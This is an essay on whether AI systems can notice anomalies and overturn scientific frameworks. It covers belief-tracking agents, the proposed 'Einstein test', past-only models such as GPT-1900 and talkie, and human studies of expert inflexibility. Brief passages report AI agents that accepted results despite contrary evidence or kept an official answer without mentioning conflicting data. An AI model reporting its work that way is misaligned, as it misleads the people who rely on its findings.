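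A simple check would have caught four of the seven faulty explanations. The check is to use the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a distance the agent did not rely on, and compare that prediction with the data there. Catching the other three required someone who already knew the right measure. Eulig classified the runs alone and devised the checks afterwards, so the study shows that such errors occur but not how common they are. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar behaviour on open research problems. In its manual review of 64 submissions from nine agents, one recurring fault was accepting results as satisfactory despite evidence against them.

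### Whether recording beliefs helps

Agents that notice conflicts but do nothing about them could be made to write down their beliefs and update them after each result. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that this kind of software around the language model can fix the problem. In their statistical model, the surrounding software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the language model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But they compared only two general-purpose set-ups, neither designed to make an agent track its beliefs.

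In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a research agent that follows data contradicting its expectations. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register with a probability, and it can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported when the probability is 0.8 or above and refuted when it is 0.2 or below. On a question about crystal structures, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, while the agent with the register updated its beliefs regularly.

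That contrast is unsurprising, because the system is designed to make such updates. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the agent's conclusions were more often correct, and the agent itself certified that its evidence was sound. It also never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7, and a register would need to help with strong expectations like these. Those high ratings may all have been justified, or the agent may not have tested the hypotheses hard enough.

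Yu and colleagues provide better evidence. Keeping a running record of hypotheses and evidence improved accuracy on problems with altered physical laws. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the model recognised a conflict but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, so about three-fifths of these failures remained. Claims that the model's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Removing only the step that updates beliefs cut accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9% on a set of chemistry problems, and from 60.9% to 57.7% on the physics problems.

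*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its agent keeps several rival causal models and chooses experiments for which they predict different results. It records each model's prediction before seeing the result, then revises the models that were wrong and discards any revision that conflicts with earlier observations. On DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark with invisible particles and other hidden structure, this raised GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt from 7.3% to 56.4%. The 7.3% baseline looks too low, since Wiemann and colleagues had measured 21.7% for the same model, but even 21.7% is less than half of 56.4%. Putting beliefs into words was not enough, since another method in the comparison, which has agents revise scientific principles written in ordinary language, reached only 9.1%.

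Part of the improvement may come from a hint. The method gives the agent a short list of permitted revisions, including adding a hidden factor, the idea the models had missed in Wiemann and colleagues' tests. The list makes up for that omission only because its designers knew that hidden causes might matter.

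## Whether AI can replace a framework, tested with old texts and in mathematics

The physicists who replaced Newton's theory of gravity had no list of permitted revisions like the one EvoSCM's designers gave their agent. To find out whether AI could replace a theory without such a list, researchers can wait for it to make a comparable discovery, or they can train a model only on what people knew before a past discovery and see whether it makes the same one.

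### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis proposed the second approach at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants to train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would see success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, discusses another version, in which knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must arrive at special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905.

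The cutoff date changes what the test measures. General relativity grew out of the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which Einstein had in 1907 and published soon afterwards. By 1911 he had also published a prediction that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would therefore start with Einstein's central insight and only have to find the equations, though that took Einstein four more years. A model trained only on English texts would probably lack these papers, which were in German, but it would also lack much of the work Einstein was responding to.

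Five academics published a more detailed version of the test in May 2026. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough, without the system's developers knowing in advance which one, and gives the system a curated collection of earlier knowledge. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

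Allowing experiments is a strength, because a system that can only read is limited to the evidence people wrote down. But the testers choose the problem, so the system never has to identify one itself. The pass mark is also severe. The draft of general relativity that Einstein published in 1913 would have failed, because it had the wrong equations despite having most of the right principles.

A system that proposed a new theory for every discrepancy could also pass this test if the testers chose only discrepancies that needed one. The test would be more informative if it included cases like the moon's perigee, where the error was in the calculation and not in Newton's law. The test also needs a human comparison. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals as Einstein, and almost none came close to general relativity, so a model that failed would have done no worse than nearly every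 expert of the time.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore have to train models from scratch on only older texts.

### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

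The independent researcher Michael Hla has made the most direct attempt so far. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it on physics texts and example answers to physics questions, and finally used reinforcement learning on "contradictions", experimental observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model had to reason out why the physics it had learned failed. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

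One of the contradictions is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, brighter light should knock them out with more energy. In fact brighter light only releases more electrons, and the energy of each depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in separate packets, or quanta, each with energy

*E* = *hν*,

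where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant.

The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of a *Nature* feature, that Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is very close to the idea of quanta, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency, so it doesn't explain why colour matters. The idea may also have come from earlier physics. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

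Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment. In a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space, dropped objects would appear to fall to the floor just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Describing this scene to a model gives away a good part of the answer. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model still failed on most of its problems. It usually imitated the language of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

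Hla's experiment tests diagnosis and revision but not flagging, because every problem stated that classical physics had failed. A model trained this way might conclude that classical physics had failed even when shown something it explains well. The extra physics training could also hinder the model. Old textbooks supply the mathematics that a new theory needs, but they teach it together with waves in the ether and a single universal time, the assumptions the model has to give up.

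### How much the past-only models know

Two larger models make it easier to judge GPT-1900's failures. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe it as the largest model of its kind they know of. TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, stops at 1913. Its developers, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave several models a set of grade-school science questions and asked the past-only ones about historical events from before their cutoffs:

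| Model | Text up to | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so GPT-1900's score on the harder ones is no better than guessing. The questions are in modern English, which puts the older models at some disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in an older style, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But style explains only part of the gap between the models. A model that struggles with grade-school science was unlikely to discover quantum theory, so its failure is almost no evidence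 of what a more capable model could do with the same texts.

Building a more capable model is difficult because old text is limited and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much more capable than GPT-1900 but still far behind the models that now prove new theorems.

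Models trained only on old text show some ability to use ideas from after their time. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. One model was shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In this test, however, people supplied the new framework and the model only had to use it.

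### What surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later history was to talkie-1930. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes).

A model that gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120 has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, Luo and colleagues found a similar rise that started around each past-only model's cutoff. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such rise.

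This is a familiarity signal that measures how predictable the wording is. Wording can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the model's framework. A sentence about a new brand of television might be less predictable to a 1913 model than one reporting that light bends as it passes the sun, because the second sentence uses only familiar words. Researchers also calculate the score from the model's probabilities, so it doesn't show that the model is objecting to anything.

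A rise in surprise also doesn't prove that a model's knowledge stops at the intended date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested models of classical Chinese, including one trained on texts from before 1840, on a set of historical annals. Even a model whose training collection contained those annals needed about 9% more bits per character for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The later passages were evidently harder to predict whether or not a model had read them.

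### How later knowledge leaks in

An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws, although its training texts were supposed to stop at the end of 1930. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get into the training texts because old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI-based transcription software tends to insert modern facts into old pages.

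Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals. Catalogues often list a journal under the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had passed the filter.

In their tests, no past-only model fully recalled more than 0.1% of events from after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events it should have learned. If it recalls leaked events equally rarely, the true amount of leaked material is about 16 times what the test found.

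Chat training can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and one version ended up talking in listicles. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern model. Luo and colleagues took more care, limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to common function words and words from the old passages the answers were based on.

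A few leaks of later text hardly matter to a historian who wants to know how people talked in 1913, but they could ruin an Einstein test, because a single footnote can contain the principle of equivalence. If a past-only model did produce general relativity, the first step would be to search its training data for traces of Einstein's work.

### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that current language models could pass even with perfect data. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when someone who knows that rain wets the street sees rain and concludes that the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction is guessing an explanation, such as a burst pipe when the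 street is wet on a dry morning. Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. In his view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they lack the means for abduction.

He begins with induction. For a falling object, Newton's theory gives

*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*ₘ*g*,

where *m*ᵢ is the object's resistance to acceleration, *m*ₘ is the mass on which gravity acts, *a* is its acceleration and *g* is the strength of gravity. All objects fall alike only if the two masses are equal, and by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they were, to within one part in a billion. Newton's theory was consistent with this but left it as an unexplained coincidence. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. Even the unexplained part of Mercury's motion was only about one part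 in 12.5 million of the planet's total movement around the sun.

Zahavy is right that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would barely change an average error. But astronomers compared it with the precision of their measurements, and by that standard it was obvious. An AI system that checked its errors the same way would find it too. It might then explain the discrepancy with an unseen planet, as Zahavy expects, but the astronomer Le Verrier did the same when he proposed Vulcan.

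This part of the argument also applies better to a network trained on orbits than to a language model. Language models learn from text, and the physics writing of the time included objections to Newton's theory that were unrelated to failed predictions. The physicist Ernst Mach, for example, had attacked Newton's idea of absolute space decades earlier. A model could learn from such criticism that the theory had problems even if every planet was exactly where the theory predicted.

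Zahavy thinks an AI could do much of the deduction behind relativity but could not choose the new assumptions the theory needed. In his view, it could plausibly notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it finds a bug in code. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive general relativity and Mercury's orbit. It might also catch the false assumption about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein for two years.

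Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, relay an objection that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that Einstein's elevator thought experiment isn't necessary to arrive at the theory, but a model with a 1911 cutoff couldn't take Feynman's route because quantum field theory did not exist yet.

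### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy thinks language models miss this step because they have no body. In his account, Einstein found the principle of equivalence by imagining what a person in the elevator would feel, while language models handle words about physics without access to the things those words describe. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where they could, for example, cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

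This is the least convincing part of his argument. Einstein had never stood in a box accelerating through empty space, and anyone who knows Newton's laws can work out on paper that objects in it would seem to fall together. Einstein's contribution was to treat this effect as real gravity. A simulator could show acceleration and gravity side by side without settling whether to treat them as the same thing.

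Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size *hν*, an idea that no bodily experience suggested to him. They argue that he had to propose this because classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. They also argue that language models lack a physical mechanism that penalizes such errors heavily enough to make the models abandon a rule.

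Their example is better than their explanation. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that matched new measurements of heat radiation, and only afterwards looked for the reason it worked. He later recalled that "a theoretical interpretation had to be found at any cost". He began with a good fit to data, which is what machine learning does best, and the invention came when he tried to explain it. General relativity is an unusually favourable case for Zahavy because there was so little data, whereas quantum theory had plenty.

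*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) points out that a single documented case is enough to refute the claim that machines can never do something, though it can't establish how often they would succeed. Zahavy names the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver guesses a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test of the reasoning half of Einstein's leap. Since he wrote, the best models have reached the human level on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version.

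### Giving up a default answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to make the jump measurable. In a simple version of their task, a model gets a chain of three sets, each linked to the next. The first and last sets contain one item each, and the model has to fill in the middle one. The natural choice is a single item. The researchers then require the middle set to have at most three items and an operation that leaves the linked item in place, moves at least one other item, and restores everything when applied twice. The only solution is then a set of three items, in which the linked item stays in place and the other two swap.

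Three of the strongest models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models in the study, only one of 13,300 constrained responses gave the natural answer.

So models readily give up a default and invent new elements when a stated requirement rules it out. But Shi and colleagues supplied the requirements and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein's leap also involved proposing both. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra quickly accepted altered physical laws when they were among the options but struggled to think of them itself.

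### Conjectures and assumptions that AI has overturned

Mathematics provides firmer evidence, because AI has recently overturned several things that specialists believed or relied on. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments with Vafa, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. But the system had also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which Mullainathan contrasted with Einstein's more unexpected leap.

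*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could have an exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was a similar claim about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, with an exponent of 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

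The improvement has no practical use. Doubling the list now multiplies the work by 3.998 instead of 4, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new exponent halved the number of steps. But the hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 2. Researchers had used these two hypotheses for years to argue that many other problems must be hard, and those arguments no longer hold.

In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every operator of a certain broad kind on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the sort of space used in quantum mechanics, must have an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator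 with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, while their study was under way, AI models also contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about systems of polynomials.

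Mossel warns in *The Refutability Gap* that it is hard to verify that an AI finding is new when nobody can search the model's training data. This is a good reason for caution about many supposed discoveries, but it applies less here because a model can't have copied a complete solution that didn't exist. It may still have picked up parts of the method from work that few people had read.

### From proofs to physics

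A language model found a proof that the 3SUM hypothesis is false, even though many papers on algorithms take it for granted. This refutes a common view, stated in Huxiu's commentary, that AI judges what is reasonable by the knowledge in its training data and won't question that knowledge's core premises. The results in mathematics also make Zahavy's distinction between deduction and abduction less clear. Checking a counterexample is deduction, but someone first has to think of the right object to construct, and no rule of logic supplies it. Zahavy limits the argument about sensory grounding to the physical sciences but says that every field needs the jump. If so, AI seems to have made at least small jumps in mathematics.

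None of these results changed the axioms of mathematics, however, so they are more like the discovery of Neptune than the discovery of relativity. Mathematicians also label their unproved beliefs as conjectures and hypotheses, so a model doesn't have to notice for itself that one might be false. Physicists before Einstein treated time as the same for everyone in almost every calculation without calling this an assumption, so he had to recognize that it was one.

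Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to people predicting after each mathematical success that AI will solve physics next. Models already have a good command of existing physics. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests and found that only 12 contained real physics errors. Most of the others were marked wrong because of flaws in the tests, and after corrections the best scores reached 94%. But these tests measure how well a model works within present-day physics, not whether it could replace any of it.

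Checking is a bigger difference between the two fields. Uzunoglu and colleagues divide the statements missing from a model's training data into a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger mass of arbitrary falsehoods. If the candidates that a model proposes from the frontier have an average probability *γ* of being true, then

expected discoveries / expected false statements = *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

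At *γ* = 0.5 the model produces one falsehood for every discovery, and at *γ* = 0.01 it produces 99 per discovery. A model that never makes a false statement can't make discoveries of this kind. This complicates the proposal to train models not to guess, since a bold hypothesis is a guess until someone tests it. A model could avoid the conflict by labelling its guesses, but someone would still have to find out which ones were right.

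In mathematics, a proof checker can reject 99 bad arguments and keep the good one with little computation. Physics has no equivalent for theories of nature. A theory can be free of contradictions, agree with every existing measurement and still be wrong, and the experiment that would show the error may not be possible yet. Astronomers first observed starlight bending near the sun as general relativity predicted during a solar eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory. A machine with a hundred rival theories of gravity would have needed a way to choose which one justified an expedition to observe the eclipse.

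## Experiments on how human experts handle the unexpected

Most of the AI experiments with altered laws or edited data had no human comparison group, but since the 1940s psychologists have studied how people, including some of the best in their fields, react to violated expectations.

### Playing cards in the wrong colour

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The exposures lengthened from 10 milliseconds to one second, and the students said what they saw each time. A card counted as recognised after two correct answers in a row.

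On average, the students needed to see an ordinary card for 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and a wrong-coloured card for 114 milliseconds. They recognised every ordinary card when shown it for 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about 10% of the wrong-coloured cards even when shown them for a full second.

The most common reaction was to see an ordinary card, which 27 of the 28 students did at least once. They would confidently call a red six of spades either the six of spades or the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. When the card was a red spade or club, half the students saw a compromise between red and black, describing it as purple, brown or black in red light. Sixteen became confused at some point, including one who said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Students often recognized the card correctly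 all of a sudden, with some embarrassment about their earlier answers.

Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what. Six complained that the symbols on the card pointed the wrong way. They had mistaken the black hearts for upside-down spades, so they noticed an anomaly but attributed it to the symbols' orientation instead of their colour. Four of the six later recognised the card, and the other two never did.

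Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they don't expect. But many of the errors could be sensible guesses from poor evidence. Suppose a student glimpses a spade, and what they see is 20 times as likely if the spade is red as if it is black, but they believe that only 1 spade in 10,000 is red. After the glimpse, the odds are still about 500 to 1 in favour of black. If the student has already met a red spade and now thinks that 1 in 5 might be red, the same glimpse makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of red.

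The students improved with experience. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a wrong-coloured card if it was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognised one such card, and 84 if they had seen two or three. Practice with the device doesn't explain the improvement, because seeing ordinary cards first did not help. The trend is more reliable than the exact times, which can't be plain averages of the same trials as the 114 milliseconds because they would put the overall average at 190 or more.

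Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in 2011. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed and quotes a conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". But sensible guessing doesn't explain all the original results. In six cases, a student gave the same kind of wrong answer more than 50 times, at exposures as long as a full second, which is ample time to see whether a card is red or black.

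### A good move that hides a better one

A familiar idea can also stop people from finding a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, which could all be solved by the same method. He then gave them a puzzle that needed a different, simpler method, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the earlier puzzles.

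In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether this happens to experts in their own field. They showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shorter one. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every young player learns, and the other was a less familiar mate in three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

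| Players | Standard deviations above the average rating | Found the shorter mate with the famous one available | Found it with the famous one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

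The famous mate reduced the experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none did.

The grandmasters' perfect score came from only six players, and the researchers' statistical model puts an average grandmaster's chance of success at 64%. But the pattern held in a second experiment with four other positions, where grandmasters and international masters found 92% of the best moves, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

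A third experiment came closer to a framework failure. Its 12 players all specialised in the same opening and knew that a certain plan failed when a bishop stood on a particular square. They correctly rejected the plan in one position. In the next position, the bishop was still there, but other changes had made the plan good. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players had thought of the plan and dismissed it.

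In the first experiment, players who missed the shorter mate had looked for one for about as long as those who found it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), the same researchers tracked players' eyes to see how they searched. Candidate masters said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* reports that the effect persisted after the smothered mate was blocked. Players who had already seen the position with both mates then took 78 seconds to find the shorter one, while players new to the problem took 37.

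The effect is much weaker when the familiar idea fails outright. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, made the familiar move a blunder in some positions. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked away from it. Each group had 17 players, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. Experts seem most vulnerable when the old approach still works fairly well, as Newton's theory did for nearly everything astronomers calculated.

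### A gorilla in the lungs

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 experienced radiologists five sets of lung scans and asked them to find nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last set, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out near a nodule over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule and that 20 of the radiologists did not mention it. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

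This is inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something obvious but unexpected. In the chess experiments, players rarely looked at the squares they needed, whereas many of the radiologists looked at the gorilla and still didn't report it. A crude signal of how familiar the whole scan looked might have caught the gorilla, since nothing like it appears in ordinary lung scans.

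Missing the gorilla would not have harmed a patient, and ignoring dark shapes was a reasonable way to search for bright nodules. Missing a medically important finding would be more worrying. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the problem in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that mattered, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that spotting one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to spot others.

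### Doctors with a patient who cannot breathe

The anaesthesia experiment tested diagnosis, because every doctor could see that something was wrong. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analyses Rudolph's observations of 39 advanced trainees in a simulated operating theatre. Each took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall. Asthma, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were all plausible causes, but each conflicted with some of the evidence. The real cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube.

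Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they approached the problem:

| Approach | Doctors | Solved the breathing problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

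Fixated doctors kept returning to one wrong diagnosis despite evidence against it. The largest group, the "vagabonds", considered the most diagnoses but jumped from one to the next without testing any properly, and none of them solved the problem. Considering more possibilities, the usual advice for fixated doctors, was therefore not enough. The successful doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses than the vagabonds and worked through more of the standard steps for ruling them out.

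Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of how this happens. As a diagnosis comes to seem more plausible, the doctor gives new signs less weight, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor becomes fixated on it. But *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, a later account of the work, argues that this confirmation bias can also help. A doctor who, much like the vagabonds, dropped a diagnosis at the first contrary sign would never finish testing it.

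The number of treatment steps helped to define the groups, so the differences in that column are partly a result of how the groups were defined. The outcome is better evidence, since 7 of the 9 adaptive doctors solved the problem and none of the other 30 did. Rudolph, in *Into the big muddy and out again*, attributes the failures to limits in reflection, communication and metacognition rather than weak technical knowledge. Johnson and colleagues explain AI's trouble with novel situations in a similar way.

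### Eight responses to anomalous data

Unlike the doctors, who had minutes to act, scientists and students can spend years explaining an anomaly away. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) described seven ways people respond to data that conflict with their theories. After a further study, *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) added an eighth, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The example of the eighth response below is invented, and the other examples come from Chinn and Brewer's reviews of history and education research.

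| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | Palaeontologists held a conference on mass extinctions without mentioning the iridium that suggested a meteor impact |
| Rejecting | No | No | Students who thought a bulb uses up current saw equal readings on both sides of it and said the apparatus was broken |
| Being uncertain | Undecided | No | A student can't decide whether to trust the two meters |
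| Excluding | Not necessarily | No | Children who believed that blocks balance at the middle called blocks with hidden weights impossible to balance |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | No | The physicist Ampère left one of his own results unexplained for over two years |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | No | Some scientists argued that the iridium had seeped down from limestone above |
| Making a peripheral change | Yes | Only at the edges | An opponent of Galileo accepted the moon's mountains but encased them in a perfect, transparent crystal sphere |
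| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, for Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

The historical examples are selected cases, so they show that scientists respond in these ways but not how often. The first seven responses are sometimes correct, as when astronomers made a peripheral change by adding Neptune to the solar system. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great discovery would be right 95% of the time.

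The classification also helps describe the AI agents that saw reversed gene data. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the data when it concluded that a column was mislabelled. Agents that kept the official answer without mentioning a conflict may have ignored or rejected the data.

### Whether expertise blinds people or sharpens them

According to one account, expertise makes people less flexible. Practice makes a procedure automatic, which makes it fast but hard to stop. Kuhn thought that the inventors of new paradigms were almost always young or new to their field. If this account is right, experts should miss more than beginners when the usual approach stops working. According to the rival account, experts notice small violations because they have stored more patterns in finer detail and so have more precise expectations. Noticing a violation certainly requires some expectation, because a person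 who had never seen a pack of cards would find nothing odd about a red spade.

The chess results suggest that richer expectations help experts handle the unexpected. The strongest players were the least affected by the familiar mate. When Bilalić and colleagues tried the position on players weaker than candidate masters, all of them missed the shorter mate too, so knowing less did not protect them. But the rules of chess never changed, so the experts' knowledge remained valid.

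An experiment that changed the rules of bridge provides better evidence for entrenchment. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, deep changes to the game disrupted experts more than novices, though the experts still played better. They object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert. That objection is fair if the question is how experts perform in their own field. But a framework fails when the situation has changed so that the expert's knowledge no longer fits, which makes the bridge experiment more relevant to framework failure than their own.

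The two accounts also predict different things. If changed rules cut experts' scores from 90 to 70 and novices' from 50 to 45, the experts have lost more but still play better. Entrenchment explains the size of the loss, but the final score is the better guide to whom to rely on. The evidence that experts lose more is also sometimes weak. One study found that waiters and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found that people experienced in handling liquids were better.

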